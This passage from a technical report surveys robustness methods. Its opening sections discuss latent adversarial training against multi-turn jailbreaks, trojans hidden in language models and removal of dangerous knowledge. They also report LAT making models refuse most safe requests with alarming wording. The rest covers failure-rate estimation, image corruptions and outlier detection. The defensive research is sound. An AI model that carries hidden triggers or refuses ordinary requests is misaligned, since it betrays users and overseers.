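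Self-RedTeam trains models on single requests, and its protection was weakest against attacks with a different structure. When an attack spread a request over several turns of conversation, its success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 88% to 80%.

### Perturbing the activations instead of the text

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does away with the search for text. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, much as AdvBN does with image features. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the objective

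$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where the early layers f turn the prompt x into activations and the later layers g turn these into an answer. For each training prompt, the program finds the change δ within the limit ε that most raises the loss. It then adjusts the model to give the desired answer y in spite of that change. Activations are continuous, so gradients work as they do for images.

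LAT might also expose failures that no known prompt triggers. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, considers a model that misbehaves only if its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can write that input, but some of the network's activations must encode that the solution is present, and an adversary could change those directly.

The limit on the adversary has to be chosen carefully. An adversary that could freely change the last layer could force the model to output any word, whatever the earlier layers had computed, and training could not prevent this. Jermyn would therefore keep the adversary away from the last few layers and restrict how many activations it changes and by how much. A commenter pointed out that if the activation that registers the solution is normally near zero and jumps to a very large value, an adversary limited to small changes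 won't set off the bad behaviour.

Another objection is that many perturbed states could never occur. Suppose a layer has two units, and the second is always exactly double the first. Changing (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2) gives a state that some input might produce, but no input can produce (1.3, 2). The problem is more severe for text, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. The states they produce are isolated points, and almost every perturbed state falls between them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce all the perturbed states, but they think the extra coverage is what allows LAT to protect against failures nobody has found. They also keep each activation within the range seen in the current batch. Even so, training may sacrifice useful behaviour to make the model robust to states it will never be in.

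Their results were mixed. On an image classifier, LAT gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to new attacks than adversarial training on pixels did. On Redwood's injury data, it did only about 1% better than perturbing the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input). They also planted trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in the language model Llama 2. LAT removed the trojans better than the embedding method with one training dataset and worse with another, and some settings made the trojans stronger.

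Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the adversary a specific aim. It looks for changes that make a chosen harmful answer ỹ more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The adversary perturbs four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The version with LAT also trains on perturbed embeddings, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of LAT.

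| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, average of six attacks | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmful answers, most successful attack | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

An experiment with trojans is better evidence that LAT can address failures whose trigger is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had hidden a trigger for harmful answers. They trained the models without using the triggers, though they had examples of harmful text. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. On one of the five, answers to prompts with the trigger averaged −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 when the training included LAT. For prompts without the trigger, scores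 were similar whether or not the training included LAT.

LAT does not reliably remove knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from models through training, with and without LAT, then retrained the models on two examples of that knowledge. The retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 60% in models trained with it.

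Later tests found a much larger drop in how often models answered safe requests. Liu and colleagues used safe requests with alarming wording, such as a question about "killing" a computer process. With LAT, the share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for a Llama 3.1 model and from 94.8% to 55.2% for a Qwen model. Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 99.8% may be higher partly because they used different requests and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They warn that LAT is hard to tune and that they tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

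Training against some internal changes can leave a model vulnerable to others. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that latent adversarial training made a Llama 2 model's refusals more resistant to interventions derived from other models but less resistant to one derived from its own activations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a simpler variant that uses random perturbations instead of adversarial ones, then blends the trained model with the original to limit the loss of ability.

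### Estimating failures that no search has found

If a model fails once in a billion requests and receives a billion requests, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A test with a million random requests would almost certainly find none. Low-probability estimation tries to calculate such rates without waiting for a failure. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, defines the quantity to estimate as

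$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

where D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model and C is a check that returns 1 for a bad output.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from another distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{C(M(x))=1\}\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the probability of x under D. Suppose q makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely, and 100 of 1,000 samples from q fail. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate under D is one in a million. This method estimates how common failures are, while an ordinary attack shows only that a failure exists.

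Unlike importance sampling, activation extrapolation doesn't have to find any failures. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would give the bad output. For example, a model outputs a certain token only when that token's logit is the largest. If that logit minus the largest of the other logits is normally distributed with an average of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, the model outputs the token about three times in ten million. A few thousand inputs are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation. The method's weakness is that it assumes the shape of the distribution, which can't be checked so far from the average with the data it uses.

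ARC's better version splits each activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing each first part with each second part turns a thousand inputs into a million combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token.

ARC tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers, using tokens whose true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method was limited to compute equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model. That many random samples would have less than a 1% chance of including a one-in-ten-million event. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method of recombining activations. The normal-distribution method was barely better than guessing the same value every time.

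ARC is still more interested in extrapolation, because some failures may be impossible to find by search. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number, finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible. But treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ that an input will produce it. If such an estimate were differentiable, developers could train a model to lower it without an example of the failure.

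LAT also works without a failing input. ARC relates it to sampling from a simple model of the activations, which adds random noise to real activations. A more accurate model of the activations would help answer the objection about impossible states, because it would assign those states little or no probability.

The experiments are still far from that use. ARC drew each input token independently, which doesn't produce real sentences. The "failure" was a single output token, which a simple filter could block. Any estimate also depends on D. If the kind of request that causes a failure has zero probability under D, even a perfect method will return zero.

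## What do generated anomalies miss about failures in the real world?

Calian and colleagues prove that training on generated corruptions helps if the generator can produce every corruption the classifier will meet in use and none of its outputs changes the correct label. Real snow, glare and dirt rarely satisfy this condition exactly, so researchers have also had to measure how much robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones.

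### The coverage condition

Let φ be the settings of a corruption, such as the density of fog, and let c_φ(x) be the image x with that corruption. An unknown distribution α describes the settings that occur in use, and β describes those that the generator produces. If f* is the rule that gives every image its correct label, the condition has two parts:

$$\alpha(W)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \beta(W)>0\ \text{ for every set } W \text{ of settings},\qquad \Pr_{\phi\sim\beta}\big[f^*(c_\phi(x))=f^*(x)\big]=1\ \text{ for every } x$$

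The first part of the condition requires coverage, and the second requires that labels stay correct. The generator doesn't have to match real-world frequencies. If a third of the signs in use have snow on them and the generator adds snow to one image in a thousand, the condition can still hold.

No corruption changes a label, so f* has zero loss even on the worst corruption of each image. Training against an adversarial generator will therefore reach a classifier with zero worst-case loss, given unlimited data, a network that can represent f*, and a generator that always finds the worst corruption. A classifier that gets the worst corruption right also gets the milder ones right, and together they include every corruption that occurs in use.

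Gaussian noise violates the second part because it can change an image's correct label. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, and its correct label is "light" if the pixel's brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If the brightness is 0.6, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it below 0.5 about 16% of the time, which makes the label "light" wrong. Weaker noise makes this rarer but never impossible, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. This is why Calian and colleagues also prove the looser bound described earlier, which allows for some uncovered corruptions and some changed labels.

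If a generator makes snow and fog but 10% of the images in deployment have glare, a classifier trained on its output can be right on every training image and still be wrong on every image with glare.

The proof also assumes that the clean images underneath the corruptions come from the training distribution. A sign with a new design isn't a corrupted version of an old one, so the theorem doesn't cover it, however many corruptions the generator can make.

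### Natural changes in photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if all the images are unmodified. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect by repeating the procedure behind the original test set.

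A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on new ones too, so the researchers subtract this effect:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-b\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and b gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁ would have. They call ρ effective robustness. Suppose ordinary classifiers with 76% on the standard test get 64% on the new photographs, and those with 78% get 66%. A training method that moves a classifier from 76% and 64% to 78% and 66% improves both accuracies but leaves its effective robustness at zero.

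Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). For norm-bounded attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most consistently, but the best of these models reduced the drop in accuracy only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

There were exceptions. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly from each other, as attacked images do from their originals. But ResNet-50s with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because the training had reduced their overall accuracy so much. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of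 11.2 points.

AdversarialAugment follows the same pattern. Calian and colleagues added it, using all four image-to-image networks, to the two random methods. Accuracy rose from 22.3% to 27.8% on ImageNet-R but fell from 60.1% to 57.6% on ImageNetV2. Plain training reached 63.0% on ImageNetV2, higher than every combination in the paper. Accuracy was about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the standard test with plain training, with the random methods, and with AdversarialAugment added, so neither the random methods nor the adversary reduced the drop on new photographs.

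Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They compared models trained on the Cityscapes photographs to label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, the average score on 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on photographs of real night, rain, snow and fog. However, these are raw scores, so a model that is better at street scenes in general will do well on both. That probably explains part of the difference from Taori and colleagues.

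The agreement also varied a lot by condition, so an engineer can't assume that a synthetic corruption predicts performance in the real condition it is named after. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867, even though the two look different to a person. For fog the correlation was only 0.349, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better, at 0.680. Changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly, with a correlation of 0.270.

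### Training helps most with similar corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest why studies of transfer disagree. They propose that robustness carries over when the training changes look similar to those in the test. They represent each kind of change by the average shift it causes in a network's features across many images, and measure the distance from the test corruption to the nearest of a large sample of training changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the classifier's error.

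One of their experiments also supports leaving frequency out of the coverage condition. They trained classifiers on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The error on impulse noise stayed low unless its share of the mixture was almost zero.

To test methods on unfamiliar corruptions, they built 30 new ones and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, with strengths set so that an ordinary classifier found both sets about equally hard. Every augmentation method did worse on the new set:

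| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3×3 | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

The advantage of Adversarial Noise Training over ordinary training shrank from 9.3 points to 3.8. Most of the remaining advantage came from a single corruption, another kind of pixel noise, on which the error was 35.8% with adversarial training and 68.6% with ordinary training. Without that corruption, the average errors were 55.9% and 56.5%. The adversarially trained classifier was worse on six of the ten corruptions, including a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. That classifier came from an earlier paper with somewhat different training settings, so the smallest of these differences may not mean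 much.

Defences against attacks are similarly narrow. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in their training.

Close resemblance to real images isn't always the best aim, though. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, trained a network on street scenes from a video game and tested it on three sets of real photographs. Repainting the game images in the styles of 10,000 paintings raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 23.1% to 32.5%, and this worked better than using styles taken from the real photographs. Eisenhardt and colleagues suggest that irregular, unrealistic textures make a network rely more on shape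 and layout. Their method has no adversary. An adversarial generator that settles on a few effective changes would lose the variety that seems to have helped here.

### The dispute over the radius

Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training with a pixel norm helps with common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues, as described earlier, found that it made an ImageNet classifier worse, while others had reported gains on CIFAR-10. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, point out that most earlier comparisons used classifiers trained for security without adjusting the radius. In their tests on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a radius of 1/255 per pixel value and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A large radius lowers accuracy on clean images so much that accuracy on corrupted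 ones falls too.

They attribute the gain at a small radius to the difference between average and worst-case training. In an image with 3,072 values, nearly all Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has almost the same size, about 55σ. Training on it teaches a classifier to handle noise of that size but doesn't guarantee that it can handle weaker noise. When every training image had noise with σ = 0.05, the classifier's loss was lowest near that strength and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training covers all sizes up to the radius. With the best settings for each method, ℓ₂ adversarial training reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and Gaussian noise reached 80.5%. Leaving half of each batch clean reduces overfitting to a single noise strength, which may be part of why that recipe worked so well for Rusak and colleagues.

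The results of Calian and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest that the choice of corruptions also matters:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Error, noise | Error, weather | Error, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per value | 86.1% | 20.6% | 25.9% | 23.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 | 91.0% | 13.9% | 19.3% | 17.4% |

Even the large radius helps on average here, because it halves the error on noise and lowers the error on blur from 32.0% to 20.3%. But it raises the error in bad weather, so whether it helps a particular user depends on whether they care more about grainy images or snow. The ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 allows a typical change of only about 2.3/255 per value, so its better result fits Kireev and colleagues' finding that a smaller radius works better.

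The gain nearly disappears on larger photographs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best ℓ₂ radius raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes within each network design. It also found that pre-training on more data improved robustness to natural changes.

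### The same tests on vision-language models

Training sets collected from across the web already contain blurred and heavily compressed images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such data. They designed six new distortions that should be rare in web images. These were hard for the models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models already matched or beat the best human observers.

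Robustness to image corruptions varies by model and setting. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models that match images with text, using corruptions chosen for each of six applications, such as medical diagnosis and manufacturing. ALIGN was the most accurate on clean images but lost accuracy under even moderate noise. CLIP was the most robust overall, but SigLIP kept more of its clean performance than CLIP did on the medical and manufacturing images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark of 14 corruptions, on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

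*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes several natural shifts for which models' accuracy on shifted images increases linearly with their accuracy on ordinary ones. Accuracy under adversarial attack doesn't follow this pattern, because ordinary models have almost no resistance to attacks, however accurate they are on ordinary images.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether robustness transfers. It compares 22 models, including standard CLIP and versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial perturbations. The fine-tuned versions were about as accurate as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but less accurate on photographs with misleading text attached, such as a cat wearing a "dog" label (31.6% correct), and on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs (34.2%). Training against small pixel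 changes gave no protection against a written label, much as the 2020 results would suggest. SigLIP2 was the most robust model overall, though the reason is unclear because its training differs from CLIP's in several ways.

### Changes outside the generator's reach

Most of the image generators in this report start from a training image and keep its label, so they leave out several kinds of change, no matter how strong the adversary is.

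A generator that adds weather or noise leaves objects in their usual context. If the training photographs show road signs beside roads, the generated ones will too, and none will show a stop sign in the back of a lorry. Such a generator also can't add classes that the designers never listed. Outlier generators are meant to produce unfamiliar objects, but a classifier's loss contains no information about what a new vehicle or road sign will look like.

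The relation between features and labels can also change. Suppose every 80 sign in the training data stands beside a metal barrier and no 30 sign does. A classifier can then use the barrier to tell the signs apart, and a generator that adds snow to each photograph leaves the barrier in place. Adversarial training can strengthen this reliance, because small pixel changes may blur the digits more easily than they hide a barrier.

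*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found evidence of this in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They kept about the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C as standard models did, but a smaller fraction on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The corruptions in ImageNet-C leave background clues in place, while ObjectNet removes many of them, so testing only on corruptions would have missed this loss of robustness.

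### A worst case is not a failure rate

A generator's objective has no term for how often a condition occurs in use. Suppose a generator finds that a sign reader does badly when low sun hits a wet windscreen, and the engineers retrain it on such images:

| Condition | Share of signs in use | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 94.9% | 1% | 2% |
| Snow | 5% | 10% | 10% |
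| Low sun, wet windscreen | 0.1% | 90% | 20% |
| All signs | 100% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The worst error rate falls from 90% to 20%, but the car now misreads more signs overall. On a route where low sun affects 2% of signs and clear weather 93%, the overall error rate would instead fall from 3.2% to 2.8%. The generator's output would be the same in both cases, so the engineers can't tell from it whether the retraining was worthwhile. Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from failures found by search, but it requires the probability of each generated image occurring in use, which nobody knows for photographs.

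The ranking of real classifiers can also reverse between tests. Calian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with AugMix and DeepAugment but no adversary. It had an average error of 8.0% on common corruptions such as noise, blur and weather, but got 0.00% of images right under an attack with an ℓ₂ radius of 1. A classifier trained with a strong form of adversarial training got 44.8% right under that attack, but its error on common corruptions was 18.8%. An engineer who ranked the two by the attack would choose the one that makes more than twice as many mistakes on common corruptions.

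Selecting inputs because a model fails on them distorts the results even when every image is a real photograph. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5%. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A score near zero on ImageNet-A therefore mostly reflects how the pictures were selected and is a poor measure of how often the model fails on photographs in general.

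### When can a model learn to reject outliers?

Generated outliers also raise a more basic question, whether any training method could learn to reject all the unfamiliar inputs a model might meet. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study a learner that trains only on normal data and must both classify normal inputs and reject outliers. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner's error approaches the lowest that any allowed classifier h could achieve, for every combination of normal data and outliers under consideration. They prove that this requires a linear condition:

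$$\min_h\big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big]=(1-\pi)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every share of outliers π from 0 up to but not including 1. R_in is the error on normal inputs and R_out the error on outliers. In other words, a single classifier must be able to do both jobs as well as separate specialists could.

The condition fails when normal inputs and outliers overlap. Suppose a system only has to decide whether an object is a traffic sign, and snow has turned 20% of signs and 50% of other objects into identical white discs. Accepting everything gives no errors on signs, and rejecting everything gives none on other objects, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single system must either accept the discs and be wrong about 50% of other objects, or reject them and be wrong about 20% of signs. If half of all inputs are signs, rejecting the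 discs is better, with an error rate of 10% instead of 25%. If 90% are signs, accepting them is better, with 5% instead of 18%. Training data that contain only signs can't show which case applies.

Detection can be unlearnable even when normal inputs and outliers don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show that in this case, for fully connected networks, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images qualify, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32×32 pixels, and the theorem guarantees success only with unlimited data. The theory is more encouraging when outliers differ clearly from normal images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

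Later theoretical results are somewhat less negative. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the analysis to the measures researchers usually report and again finds that OOD detection is learnable in some cases but not in others. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learning. Roughly, uniform learning requires a single amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learning lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement.

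Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors would fall short even where detection is possible in principle. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those in training, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

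In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had to detect dogs as outliers. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the network's training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on logits accepted over 60% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of normal images. Detection improved only slowly as models grew. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, so it could use any difference between them. Even with a very large model pre-trained on web-scale data, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set.

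The usual remedies have related limits. Measuring disagreement between models becomes less useful as normal data accumulate, because the models' predictions become more similar on outliers too. Adding a "none of these" class worked only for outliers similar to its training examples. A network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, so a car's classifier trained this way may reject more cats but misread more snowy signs. These limits also apply to generated outliers, because they enter training through the same losses.

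The phrase "wrong questions" is a little too strong. A car's designers may care less about where an image came from than about whether the classifier's answer is wrong, which its uncertainty is at least meant to indicate. The radar networks described earlier were highly accurate on clean images that their detector flagged as unfamiliar, so a perfect test of whether an image came from the training distribution would have rejected many correct answers.

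### Weaknesses that fixed tests hide

Even so, searching can find failures that fixed tests miss. The contractors who attacked the injury classifier needed only minutes to find a failure that would have taken tens of thousands of random examples to find. The failure rate in ordinary use is also the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs. Taori and colleagues say that adversarial examples matter for security whether or not they predict natural failures.

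Benchmarks also go out of date as web-scale training data come to include their distortions, but an engineer can train a new generator against each new model. As earlier sections showed, this can uncover weaknesses, such as in detectors that were nearly perfect on real house numbers but failed on generated ones.

One search by Jia and colleagues produces failures that people can describe. It evolves short prompts for an image generator, such as one about green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. For each of ten animals, it starts with 20 prompts and recombines them over eight generations, favouring those whose images fool a classifier while still matching the animal's name. Standard CLIP classified 38% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The search relied on a CLIP similarity score to keep the animals recognisable, so some images may no longer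 show the animal they are labelled as. But because the prompts use ordinary words like "foggy" and "stretching", an engineer can collect real photographs that fit them and count how many the model gets wrong.
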